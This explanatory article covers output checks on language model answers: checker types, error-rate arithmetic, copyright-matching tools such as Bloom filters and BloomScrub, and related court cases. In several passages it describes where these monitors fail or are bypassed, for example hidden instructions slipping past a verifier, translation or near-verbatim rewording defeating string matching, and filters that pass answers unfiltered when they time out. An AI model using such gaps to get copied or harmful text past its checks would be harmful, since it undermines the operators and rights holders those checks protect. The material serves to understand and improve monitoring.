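# Checking a language model's answers before they reach the user: copyright, bias, relevance, accuracy and the second model call

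## Where an output check sits and how its errors are counted

An output check is a test that software applies to a language model's answer before the user sees it, or just after. Companies use these checks to look for problems such as copied text, bias, irrelevance and factual mistakes. The industry calls them guardrails, though OpenAI's *How to implement LLM guardrails* (2023) uses the word for any "detective controls" around a model, including tests on the user's question.

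A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Training makes true and useful continuations more likely, but the procedure has no separate step for confirming that a sentence is true, original and relevant to the question. Anyone who wants such a check has to add it, usually in the wrapper, meaning the application or cloud service that sends the user's question to a model and handles the answer before the user sees it.

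### One request, from question to delivery

In this invented example, a tenant asks a housing charity's advice assistant how to recover a £900 deposit that the landlord will not return.

The wrapper first searches the charity's guidance for passages that bear on the question. Many wrappers search by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the search can find a passage headed "tenancy disputes" for a tenant who never typed the word "dispute". Here it finds the right passage, which says that tenants have three months to apply for a free dispute service.

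Next the wrapper puts the passage, the question and standing instructions into one prompt and sends it to the generator, the model that will write the answer. The draft that comes back is mostly sensible but has four faults: a wrong deadline of six months, a paragraph that appeared word for word in a newspaper, a claim that tenants on benefits tend to leave damage behind, and off-topic advice on saving for a mortgage. The wrong deadline is the fault most likely to hurt this tenant, who might apply in the fifth month and find the free service closed. The other three are as much the charity's problem as the tenant's. A test that finds one of the four faults will usually miss the rest.

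AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes how Amazon's cloud service runs these checks. The tenant's question has already passed a check of its own. If it had failed, the tenant would have received a fixed message and no answer from the model. The service now tests the draft against the policies the charity has switched on. Depending on the result, the tenant gets the draft unchanged, the draft with sensitive details masked, or a fixed message in its place.

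Products differ in what they do when a check returns no verdict. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the answer goes out unfiltered, with an error note in the accompanying data. A wrapper's owner who never looks for that note won't know that some answers went out unfiltered. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* describes a checker, built by prompting a language model, that does the opposite. If the model reaches its output limit before giving a yes or no, the software treats the empty verdict as unsafe and blocks the answer.

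Many wrappers stream an answer, showing it piece by piece while the model is still writing it, so the tenant may have read "six months" before any check has received the whole answer.

### Who can run a check, and with what information

The model's provider can run an output check. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that cut an answer off partway when its content appears to break Anthropic's policies. The wrapper then receives a successful response with the stop reason "refusal", so a monitoring system that counts only errors will not register it. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* lists separate stop reasons for safety, recitation from a source and blocklisted terms. The response can also give wrappers the log probability of each token, which measures how likely the model rated the token it picked, and the page suggests low values as one sign of invented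 content.

A provider can see the whole prompt and the whole answer, but it doesn't know how the charity views them. It receives the guidance passage as more prompt text, with nothing to mark it as the authority on deadlines. A general policy against harmful content can't be used to check whether the answer should say three months or six.

Cloud platforms sit between the provider and the application, and they can compare an answer with a source if the wrapper labels the source. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* lists the source text, the user's question and the answer as the inputs this comparison needs. If the charity's developers forget to label the passage, the platform has nothing to compare the answer with. An answer is called grounded if the supplied source supports it, but a grounded answer can still be false because the source may be out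 of date.

The application's owner has the most information and control. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five places for a check in a wrapper that the owner controls: the user's input, the retrieved passages, the course of the conversation, calls to outside tools, and the output. In OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* (2024), a worked example for a customer-support assistant, the checker receives the company's policy articles, the conversation so far and the new reply. It scores every sentence 0 or 1 on accuracy, relevance, compliance with policy and coherence, and a sentence fails if it gets a single 0. The charity could build the same thing and also check whether its guidance has changed since the last update, which neither the provider nor the platform would know, but it would have to write, test and maintain all of it. Microsoft also sells checks as separate services that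 an owner can call from its own code, which would leave the charity less to build.

### Four kinds of checker

Text matching is the simplest kind of check. The software compares the draft with a list of banned words or web addresses, or with a store of known texts, and looks for a verbatim match, a stretch identical character for character or word for word. It will find the newspaper paragraph if the store contains that newspaper. It cannot catch the wrong deadline, because that is an ordinary phrase that occurs in thousands of harmless documents.

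A classifier is a model that sorts texts into fixed categories, usually with a score for each. One of Microsoft's filters, for instance, sorts text by four types of harm and four levels of severity. Developers train a classifier on labelled examples, and it can be very small. Some classifiers take two texts and decide how they relate. The first text entails the second if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Tenants have three months to apply" entails that a tenant who applies after two months is in time, and it contradicts the draft's statement that tenants have six months.

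A small trained detector can catch more errors than a prompted language model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested detectors for cases in which an AI agent reports a task as done when it has failed. With a limit of flagging 10% of cases, a small detector built on word statistics caught 72% of the failures, while the best prompted language model caught 13% and took about 800 times as long. However, this was one narrow task with many regularities for a small model to learn. Training also largely fixes which rules an efficient classifier can apply, as *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) notes. A charity that wants a new rule about immigration advice, for example, needs new examples and another round of training.

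When the check is a prompted language model, a new rule can be added by writing another sentence in the prompt. The wrapper sends the draft and an instruction to a model called the verifier. NVIDIA's simplest template is a yes-or-no question about whether the output is illegal, unethical or harmful. The verifier may be the generator called a second time (a same-model check) or a different model (a cross-model check). Either way, it is vulnerable to some of the same problems as the generator. OpenAI's 2023 guide warned that a malicious instruction hidden in the text could get past both calls. The verifier's error rate can also depend on how the instruction is worded. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for fabricated references in scientific papers. Rephrasing the instruction changed the share of genuine references that the same model wrongly flagged by 10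 to 37 percentage points.

The remaining kind of check uses formal rules. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a service that extracts logical rules and variables from a document and then tests answers against them. For the charity, one variable would hold the deadline in months and one rule would set it at three. A draft that says six contradicts the rule, and the service can identify the rule. The result is a proof within limits, because a language model first translates the draft into logic and a valid result covers only what the variables capture. AWS gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. The claim may pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The service also ignores text unrelated to its rules, so it would not flag the mortgage digression.

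These kinds of check overlap. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* discusses Sparrow, an early DeepMind system that used a specially trained model but gave it each of its 23 rules as ordinary text. Many wrappers run several kinds together, and one OpenAI toolkit includes address lists, a moderation service and custom prompted checks.

### Counting the errors

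Each of these checkers misses some faulty answers and flags some sound ones, and the balance between the two mistakes is easy to misjudge. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the charity's assistant gives 10,000 answers, 300 of them faulty, and a check flags 80% of the faulty answers and 4% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faulty answers | 240 | 60 | 300 |
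| Sound answers | 388 | 9,312 | 9,700 |
| All answers | 628 | 9,372 | 10,000 |

The catch rate, which research papers usually call recall, is the share of faulty answers that the check flags (240 of 300, or 80%). The false alarm rate is the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags (388 of 9,700, or 4%). Precision is the share of flagged answers that are faulty (240 of 628, or 38%). So even when a check's catch rate and false alarm rate sound good, more than six in ten of its alarms can be wrong.

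The reason is that faults are rare. A faulty answer is 20 times as likely to trigger this check as a sound one (80% against 4%), but sound answers outnumber faulty ones by about 32 to 1, and 32 beats 20. If p is the share of answers that are faulty, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f).

If the check stays the same and only p changes, its precision is 90% when 30% of answers are faulty and 17% when 1% are. When the charity moves to a better generator, its check will therefore look worse, because there will be fewer faults to find. For the same reason, precision measured on a test set where half the answers are faulty is a poor guide to precision in a product where few are.

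The citation tools show this. More than half the entries in the main test sets were faulty, but Kim and colleagues also calculated precision for a more realistic error rate of 2%. Among the tools they had not developed alongside the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest precision, at about 16%, and GPT-5.1 had about 4%. Gemini achieved this by flagging few entries, and it missed more than half of the faulty references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of them, but its false alarm rate was 16%, so its precision by the same formula is around 10%. Some small open-weight models flagged more than 95% of all entries, which ensures a high catch rate but makes the flags useless.

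Whether 38% is bad depends on what happens to flagged answers. If they go to a human reviewer, the reviewer finds 240 faulty answers among the 628, compared with about 19 in 628 answers picked at random. If the check blocks them, 388 people don't get sound advice. In both cases, 60 faulty answers still reach users.

A check's scores also depend on which outcome the study counts as a hit. OpenAI's hallucination notebook reports a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 1.00, and concludes that its check identifies hallucinations accurately. But the code counts a pass as a hit. The 0.97 means that 97% of the sentences that passed came from accurate replies, and the 1.00 means that, after rounding, every sentence from an accurate reply passed. A check that passed all of the charity's 10,000 answers would get the same two scores, because 9,700 of those answers are sound. The notebook's check may be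 much better than that, but neither figure gives its catch rate.

The 80% and the 4% depend on the checker's threshold. Most checkers produce a score, and the threshold is the score at which the verdict changes from pass to fail. In AWS's example, the grounding check blocks any answer that scores below 0.7, and raising that number blocks more faulty answers but also more sound ones. A more lenient setting of the charity's check might catch 60% of faults with a false alarm rate of 1%. It would then raise 180 true alarms and 97 false ones, for a precision of 65%, and let through 120 faulty answers, compared with 60 at the stricter setting. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

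Error rates can also change when the owner has changed nothing. AWS automatically updates the models behind its checks and advises customers to keep testing. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 through a hosted service on the same references in May and September 2026, and its false alarm rate rose from about 7% to about 15%. At a 2% fault rate, an increase of that size cuts precision roughly in half.

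## Checking for copied text and code

The newspaper paragraph in the tenant's draft is grammatical and on topic, like the rest of the answer, and nothing in its wording shows that it was copied. The check can detect the copying only by comparing the draft with that newspaper or with an index of its text.

A wrapper could instead ask a verifier model whether the paragraph looks copied. The model might recognise a famous passage, since language models can reproduce some of the works in their training data. But *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that a model's weights hold statistical relationships, not a database of documents. The verifier therefore has no stored documents to search. Its answer would be a guess from memory and style, and a local newspaper's report on rents has probably had little effect on the weights.

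Telling the generator not to copy doesn't work well either. In *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) told a model that had memorised news articles not to copy. On one set of articles, the longest copied stretch was 542 characters with or without the instruction. On another set, it was 314 characters without the instruction and 575 with it.

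### What Azure and Copilot match

Microsoft sells a check of this kind, protected material detection, through its Azure cloud platform. The text version covers four categories. It treats more than 11 words of a song's lyrics as a violation. For news, the limit is 200 characters, whether the answer repeats an article verbatim or is "substantially similar" to a block of it. For recipes, the limit is 40 characters and applies only to anecdotes, inventive names and colourful descriptions, because lists of ingredients and basic cooking steps have little or no copyright protection. The fourth category, "web content", covers only the health site webmd.com, also with a limit of 200 characters.

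A newspaper paragraph is usually much longer than 200 characters, so this check should flag the tenant's draft if the index includes that newspaper. Microsoft's guide does not list the newspapers in the index. None of its four categories is for books, but it describes a marketing agency using the service to catch excerpts from books and an e-learning company using it to catch passages from textbooks. A buyer who read only those scenarios would expect the service to cover more than the four categories.

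Text matching is not enough to check some of Microsoft's rules. A summary of a news article is acceptable if it is brief, factual and clearly cited, and doesn't paraphrase a substantial part of the original. The guide does not explain how the software determines what is substantial.

Azure's code version compares answers with code from GitHub, where programmers share much of the world's open-source software. Microsoft warns customers that the index stops at 6 April 2023, so a library first published in 2024 can appear whole in an answer without a match. This gap grows each year as programmers publish new code.

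GitHub uses a more up-to-date index for Copilot, its own coding assistant. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the company first let developers block suggestions with 150 or more characters matching public code, ignoring whitespace, in June 2022. It now counts lexemes, the smallest meaningful units of a program, such as a name, a number or an operator. Salva, in *Establishing trust in using GitHub Copilot*, gives the current limit as 65 lexemes, which is still about 150 characters. The count ignores spaces and line breaks, so two programs with different layouts can still match.

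A user or an organisation chooses between two settings. With "Block", most Copilot products compare a suggestion and the code around it with the index and withhold the suggestion if there is a match or "a near match", a term GitHub does not define. With "Allow", the developer gets the suggestion along with the address of each matching public file and the file's licence, if GitHub finds one. In the code editor, Copilot reports these matches only for suggestions that the developer accepts and leaves unaltered. GitHub reports that typically less than 1% of suggestions match. The index covers every public repository on GitHub.com, but no private repositories or code from other sites. GitHub refreshes it every few months, so it can miss new code and point to files that have since been moved or deleted.

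GitHub suggests that users test the feature by typing the start of a function called fizzBuzz, a beginners' exercise that prints numbers and replaces some of them with words. Copilot usually completes it in the standard way, and the match appears in the log. GitHub's sample log lists two public copies, one under the GPL-3.0 licence and one with no licence that GitHub could identify. Many beginners have solved this exercise in the same few lines, so the match is not evidence that anyone copied the code from either file. A developer reading the log still has to decide whether the licence matters.

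Copilot's coding agent, which works on a task by itself and can propose a finished set of changes, doesn't support the Block setting. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) explains that under a Block policy the agent's matching code still goes through, with a link to the original in the session log. A company that chose Block and never opens those logs may wrongly believe that the agent's matching code is being blocked.

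### Google's recitation stops

Google's Gemini models have a check that can stop an answer while it is still being written, with the stop reason RECITATION. According to Google Cloud, a response can also include citations, each with its start and end position in the answer and the source's address, title, licence and publication date. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* is vague about what the check compares, stating that the output "may resemble certain data", and gives no match length.

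Developers have complained on Google's forums that the check stops work on their own documents. Daniel, who posted *finishReason*, runs a legal assistant that analyses contracts, leases and court reports uploaded by its users. Answers broke off partway, and users got a generic error. In one case, the check stopped the model after 347 tokens of output on a prompt of about 255,000 tokens. The returned message also lacked a field that Daniel's software library expected, so the library reported malformed data instead of the real reason. Some of these stops may have occurred because leases and contracts are full of standard clauses that also appear in published documents, but Daniel's post contains only the question and no answer from Google.

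In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, Halas was translating and modifying pages from a personal website, and every source that Google cited was that same website. The filter had identified the source correctly but had no information about who owned it, and a forum reply confirmed that there was no way to supply any. In *Encountering the finishReason*, a developer with full rights to a set of documents describes trying to extract their text. Neither stating the permission in the prompt nor describing the job as optical character recognition (converting scanned pages into text) made a difference. Another developer, in *Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search*, got the recitation stop every time on the same prompt about privately stored files. The service counted 770 tokens and returned an empty answer.

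Even public documents can trigger Gemini's recitation check. In *RECITATION just started out the blue*, Martin_Phee describes processing 3,000 PDFs in a day without trouble. The next day, files freely available on the US Food and Drug Administration's website began to fail, and Google cited a patent application that Martin_Phee had never used. The model was the older Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the stops have continued. A developer logged one on Gemini 3.5 Flash on 18 June 2026, in *Gemini 3.5 Flash API returns empty output file for specific stage2_chunk requests*.

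People post on these forums because something has gone wrong, so we can't tell from their reports how often it does. The reports do reveal a weakness in Google's advice, which is to make the prompt more unusual and raise the temperature, a setting that makes the model choose less probable tokens more often. This may help a developer who wants an original blog post, but it introduces mistakes when a developer wants the exact text of a scanned contract.

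### How a Bloom filter finds a match

An index of news articles holds a very large number of short strings, and the check has to search it for every stretch of every answer. Zhang and colleagues do this with a Bloom filter, a data structure Burton Bloom described in 1970. It is a compact record of the strings in a collection, used only to test whether a given string is among them.

A Bloom filter starts as a row of m bits, all set to 0, and uses h hash functions. Each hash function turns a string into a position in the row that looks random but is always the same for that string. To add a string, the software computes its h positions and sets the bits there to 1. To look a string up, it computes the positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the string was never added, because adding it would have set that bit to 1 and nothing sets a bit back to 0. The filter therefore has no false negatives,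 meaning it never misses a string in the collection.

It does produce false positives. Other strings may between them have set all h bits, and then the lookup reports a hit for a string that nobody added. How often this happens follows from counting. Setting one random bit leaves a given bit untouched with probability 1 − 1/m. Adding N strings means setting a bit hN times, so a given bit is still 0 afterwards with probability (1 − 1/m)^(hN), which is very close to e^(−hN/m). The rest of the bits are 1. A new string gets a false hit only if all h of its positions are 1, so

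false positive rate = (1 − e^(−hN/m))^h.

With 10 bits for each stored string and 7 hash functions, hN/m is 0.7 and about half the bits are 1. The false positive rate is then 0.503^7, or about 0.8%.

The filter saves a lot of memory. Suppose an archive has 28,000 articles of 5,000 characters each, and the index holds every 25-character string in them, including overlapping ones. That is about 140 million strings. Storing them in full would take 3.5 gigabytes, at one byte per character, while the filter takes 175 megabytes. Once the filter exists, the software also no longer needs the articles themselves.

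At a false positive rate of 0.8%, a wholly original 2,000-character answer would produce about 16 false hits, because it contains 1,976 stretches of 25 characters. The remedy is to count only runs of hits. If an answer repeats 50 characters from an article, characters 1 to 25 are a hit, characters 2 to 26 are another, and so on up to characters 26 to 50, which makes 26 hits in a row. In general, k consecutive hits on strings of length n form a quote of n + k − 1 characters.

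Each lookup has a 0.8% chance of being a false hit, so the probability that 26 given lookups are all false hits is 0.008 to the power of 26, less than 1 in 10^54. This assumes the lookups are independent, which is reasonable because a good hash function sends even two strings that overlap in 24 characters to unrelated positions.

A false hit right beside a genuine run still makes the quote look one character longer than it is, so a 49-character quote will occasionally count as 50. The software can also report a long quote that no single article contains, if all its 25-character pieces appear in the archive but come from different articles. Zhang and colleagues welcome this because it catches passages assembled from several overlapping quotations. A Bloom filter returns only yes or no, so it can't supply the link and licence that Copilot's log provides. A wrapper that needs those has to keep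 a different kind of index.

### BloomScrub, step by step

BloomScrub is Zhang and colleagues' method for removing the quotes that the filter finds. It works as follows:

1. The generator writes an answer, and a counter of rewrites starts at zero.
2. The software looks up every 25-character stretch of the answer and merges consecutive hits into quotes. It first evens out differences in spacing, punctuation and capital letters.
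3. If the longest quote is shorter than a chosen threshold, such as 50 characters, the user gets the answer.
4. Otherwise the software inserts the quotes into a prompt and sends it, with the answer, to a second model, which rewrites the answer to get rid of them.
5. The rewritten answer replaces the old one, the counter goes up by one, and the software returns to step 2 unless the counter has passed its maximum.
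6. If the rewrites run out and a long quote was still there at the last check, the user gets a one-line apology instead of an answer.

The owner can leave out the last step, but the guarantee depends on it. Since the filter never misses a stored string, no answer with a longer quote from the archive can get past both the check and the refusal. This is what "certified" mitigation means in the paper's title. The algorithm as printed is a little too strict, because it applies the final test to the quotes from before the last rewrite. An answer that the last rewrite repaired would still be replaced with an apology.

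BloomScrub needs only the text of the answer, so any wrapper can run it on any model. MemFree, the older method that Zhang and colleagues compared it with, works inside the generator. Each time the model is about to add a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a sequence found in the protected works. If so, it blocks the token, and the model takes its next most probable choice. This requires control over how the model picks tokens, which a wrapper that calls a provider's model usually lacks. R-CAD, another method in the comparison, requires the same control because it retrieves a protected passage and lowers the probability of the tokens that the passage would make more likely.

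The tests made copying likely, perhaps on purpose. Zhang and colleagues further trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on the articles they then tried to protect: 28,000 from the *New York Times* (the NewsSpan set) and 10,000 from CNN and the *Daily Mail* (NewsQA). They gave the model the first 200 tokens of an article and let it continue. The table shows the longest stretch, in characters, that any continuation shared with the real article. The question-answering score measures the word overlap between the model's answers to factual questions about the articles and the correct answers.

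| Method | Longest match, NewsSpan | Longest match, NewsQA | Question answering, NewsSpan | Question answering, NewsQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No protection | 542 | 314 | 47.9% | 27.7% |
| Instruction not to copy | 542 | 575 | 44.2% | 27.4% |
| R-CAD | 291 | 218 | 47.9% | 27.7% |
| MemFree | 73 | 164 | 45.0% | 25.8% |
| BloomScrub, no refusals | 54 | 50 | 47.8% | 27.7% |

BloomScrub removed nearly all the long copying and barely reduced question-answering performance. The second result is less impressive because answers to factual questions tend to be short, which leaves the rewriter little to change. Longer continuations are a better test, and a language model's ratings of them, out of five, fell modestly. On NewsQA, relevance fell from 3.5 to 3.3 and faithfulness to the real article's information from 2.8 to 2.5. On NewsSpan, both fell by 0.1.

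The longest match also covers only the continuation of the article in the prompt. After rewriting, 10.9% of BloomScrub's NewsSpan answers still contained a quote of more than 50 characters from somewhere in the whole archive. Refusals brought that to zero, as the guarantee requires, by replacing about one answer in nine with an apology. On NewsQA, they replaced about one in eighteen. An owner who accepts quotes of up to 100 characters would seldom need refusals, since almost no answers on either set had a longer quote after rewriting.

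The rewriter left long quotes in fewer answers when Zhang and colleagues showed it the exact quotes. When they only asked it to rewrite the answer, the share of answers with a quote of more than 50 characters was 16.8% instead of 10.9% on NewsSpan, and 12.1% instead of 5.6% on NewsQA.

A later study found MemFree less effective. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) tested it and other methods on six pairs of models, using passages from 16 novels still in copyright. Each pair had an ordinary model that had probably memorised some of the novels and a safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. Because any two English texts share some phrases, the safe model's overlap with the novels was the baseline. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the two models each method closed, averaged over six measures, and set 75% as the threshold for high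 protection. MemFree reached that threshold with one of the six pairs, and an instruction not to copy reached it with none.

Part of the reason is probably that four of the six measures count near-duplicates, while MemFree blocks only exact sequences. He and colleagues also gave MemFree only one retrieved passage per prompt, so it had less text to block than in Zhang and colleagues' tests. He and colleagues did not test BloomScrub.

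Their own method, Anchored Decoding, needs no index. The two models write together. At each token, the software starts from the ordinary model's probabilities and moves them towards the safe model's until the distance between the result and the safe model is within a budget. If r is the ordinary model's probability for a token and s the safe model's, the new probability is proportional to

s^w × r^(1 − w),

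where the weight w rises from 0 towards 1 as the budget tightens. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. It becomes large when the ordinary model is nearly certain of a next word that the safe model finds unlikely, which is what happens in the middle of a memorised passage. Budget that the software does not spend on ordinary sentences carries over to later ones.

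Anchored Decoding reached the 75% mark with all six pairs. With the one pair where MemFree also reached it, web sources supported 53% of the claims in Anchored Decoding's biographies, compared with 37% for MemFree, and Anchored Decoding generated text about 1.1 times more slowly than the ordinary model alone. Like MemFree, it needs control of the generator's token choices, so a charity that rents its model can't use it in place of an output check. He and colleagues found that copying clustered near the start of a continuation. This matters for output checks because, if the wrapper is streaming, a reader may see the copied lines early.

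### Copies that a matching filter misses

The largest gap is that a filter can only find text that is in its index. BloomScrub's guarantee covers only the archive its owner loaded. Adding a new work to a Bloom filter is easy, but somebody has to obtain the text first. These products don't protect novelists whose books haven't been indexed.

Near-verbatim copies are harder to catch because they differ from the original in a word here and there and may contain no identical stretch long enough to count as a match. Lemley and Cooper point to recent research in which models produced near-verbatim copies of works that researchers could not extract word for word. They consider such copies similar enough to infringe, since copyright law does not require identical text. MemFree can even create near-verbatim copies. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, about a storm approaching Bermuda, it only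 dropped two letters from a sentence and added a space, which removed the exact match but left the sentence essentially copied. BloomScrub's output was much further from the original article, probably because the second model rewrites the whole answer instead of swapping single tokens.

Non-literal copying reproduces a story's events or characters without its wording. If a model retells a novel scene by scene in new sentences, its text shares hardly any 25-character strings with the book, apart from names. Zhang and colleagues describe certified protection against this kind of copying as an open problem. An index of strings seems unlikely to provide it, because the check would have to compare plots, and it takes judgement to separate a common storyline from one that belongs to a particular author.

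Translation defeats string matching for a similar reason. Even a faithful French version of an English article contains almost none of the strings in an English index. Translating every answer back into English before the check would rarely help, because the result would rarely contain 50 consecutive characters of the original. Halas's trouble with Gemini is weak evidence that Google compares across languages, because Halas was also modifying the pages and the match may have been in the original language.

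People who set out to get copied text past a filter can also sometimes succeed.

### Matches that are harmless

A run of 26 hits in a Bloom filter makes it almost certain that a text is in the archive, but doesn't show whether the copying is a copyright problem. The two questions need separate error rates. Suppose all 100 of a filter's alarms are genuine matches, but only 20 involve copying that a rights holder could object to. The filter's precision is 100% for detecting matches and 20% for detecting copyright problems. The developers on Google's forums are complaining about the second kind of precision.

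The length of a match is a crude guide to whether it is a problem. "The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which appears in the NewsQA articles, has 62 characters. A filter with a 50-character limit flags it, although there is no other accurate way to write the church's name. Zhang and colleagues found that the long quotes left after BloomScrub's rewrites contained such names far more often than the copied text did before, because the rewriter had changed what it could and kept the names. With refusals switched on, an answer about the church is still replaced by an apology, even though the rewriter was right to keep the name. A limit can also let through a complete work, since a haiku fits easily into 200 characters.

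Raising the limit flags fewer names and stock phrases but also lets longer copies through. Azure partly addresses this by setting different limits for lyrics, recipes and news, since 11 words may be a good part of a song's chorus but very little of a news report. Zhang and colleagues suggest going further by setting the limit for each answer according to its context, but they did not try it.

No threshold can account for permission or purpose. Microsoft's guide accepts works in the public domain and works whose copyright has expired, and an index can omit them. Omitting a work doesn't solve the problem of quotation for criticism or teaching, because the same 300 characters may be fair in a review and unfair in a rival newspaper. Nor does it solve the problem of licences, because one customer may have a licence that another lacks. If the newspaper had given the housing charity permission to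 reprint its paragraph, the filter would still flag the tenant's answer.

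## Copyright law, supplier contracts and output filters

An operator's choice to run an output filter can matter in court and in its contract with a supplier, even though a filter can't determine whether a copy is lawful. The effect of that choice depends largely on whether the operator built the model or, like the housing charity, rents it.

### The EU's code for model providers

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finalised on 10 July 2025, is a set of commitments for companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU. The AI Act has required these companies to have a copyright policy since 2 August 2025, and signing the code helps them demonstrate compliance with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. The code does not apply to the charity, which only uses a model.

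In Measure 1.4 of the Code, signatories promise "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop their models reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also promise to ban infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, to warn users in the documentation. Both promises apply whether the signatory runs the finished product or supplies the model to another company, so a provider can't leave the charity solely responsible for preventing infringement.

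A provider can use a filter to keep the first promise, but the Code doesn't require one. The provider could also remove duplicates from its training data, since repetition makes a model more likely to memorise a text. The safeguards need only be proportionate, so small companies and start-ups can do less. The promise covers only training content. If the generator wrote the tenant's newspaper paragraph from memory, Measure 1.4 applies to its provider. It would not apply if the generator had copied the paragraph from an article that was never in the training data but that the wrapper had found and put in the prompt.

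The Code states that following it does not amount to compliance with copyright law, so a provider that keeps every commitment in it can still lose a copyright case.

### Filters in two American cases

Anthropic's filters helped it in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Three authors sued the company for copying their books to build a library and to train its Claude models. They argued that the trained models had memorised the books almost word for word, which Judge William Alsup assumed was true. His *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) nonetheless held that the training was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. He noted that Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to keep infringing output from reaching them, and compared this to Google Books' limit on how many snippets of a book each user can see.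 If users had seen infringing outputs, he wrote, the authors "would have a different case".

American courts weigh four factors when deciding whether a use is fair. According to the US Copyright Office's summary of *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, the absence of copied output counts in Anthropic's favour under three of them: the purpose of the copying, the amount copied and the effect on the market.

Judge Alsup did not have to decide how well the filter worked, because the authors never alleged that Claude had given users infringing copies. He also left open whether an operator may copy books to build a filter, because neither side raised the question. A Bloom filter reduces that problem because the operator can delete the texts afterwards, but somebody still has to copy them once. The filter also did not protect Anthropic over the pirated books in its library. Judge Alsup held that keeping those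 was not fair use, and Anthropic later agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*.

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers including Concord and Universal produced examples of Claude reproducing song lyrics when prompted. According to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*, Anthropic replied that it had always had guardrails against this and that any failure was a bug. The publishers asked for a preliminary injunction (a temporary order while the case continues) against both the outputs and the training.

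The publishers and Anthropic settled the part of the dispute about outputs by agreement, which Judge Eumi Lee made a court order on 2 January 2025. Anthropic must keep its existing guardrails and apply guardrails to new models and products. If lyrics get past the guardrails, the publishers can notify Anthropic, which must investigate. It must then explain in writing when and how it will deal with the problem, or state that it won't, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved guardrails in Anthropic AI dispute*. The law firm Quinn Emanuel calls the order an interim victory for the publishers, but its summary attributes the claim that the guardrails prevent infringing output to Anthropic, not the court.

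The agreement also benefited Anthropic. When Judge Lee ruled on the rest of the request in March 2025, only training was still in dispute. She denied the injunction because the publishers had not shown irreparable harm. Some of the harm they described, such as missing credits for songwriters, came mostly from outputs, which the agreement already covered.

Keeping the guardrails did not settle claims over lyrics that had already appeared in outputs. In March 2026 the publishers asked Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both in training and in outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic argues that the person who writes the prompt is the direct infringer and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs, according to the same site's *Anthropic asks for summary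 judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Anthropic also says that it has long used guardrails and later strengthened them. This could also help the publishers, who can ask why the earlier guardrails needed strengthening.

Judge Lee had not ruled by late October 2026. At a hearing that month, she suggested that AI-generated "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a second hearing, she complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output in the case, Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports.

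### Copies inside the model

Judge Alsup assumed that the models contained copies of the books and still found the training fair. A Munich court took a much stricter view of such copies in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, got ChatGPT to produce the lyrics of nine songs, some exact and some slightly altered, with prompts as simple as a request for the chorus of the pop song "Atemlos". On 11 November 2025, the court ruled that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics both in the model and in its answers (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). It ordered the company to stop both or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

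A filter could block answers containing the lyrics, but the lyrics would still be in the model. According to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court treated them as present because the model could reproduce them in a recognisable form, even though they existed there only as probability values spread across many parameters. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* therefore suggests that a provider may need licences or retraining as well as filters.

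A filter might still affect what a rights holder can prove. Without knowing exactly what was in the training data, the court compared ChatGPT's answers with the lyrics and inferred that the model had memorised them. If a filter had blocked all those answers, GEMA would have needed other evidence.

The ruling also makes filtering harder. The court held that the lyrics were still recognisable even though ChatGPT had added some words of its own, and an exact match can miss such a text. OpenAI couldn't blame the user, because GEMA's prompts were simple and OpenAI controlled the model. The court accepted that this control may pass to a user who provokes an infringing answer. CMS adds that anyone who publishes a model's output without checking it may face a claim. The charity therefore has a reason to care about the newspaper paragraph, even though it didn't train the generator.

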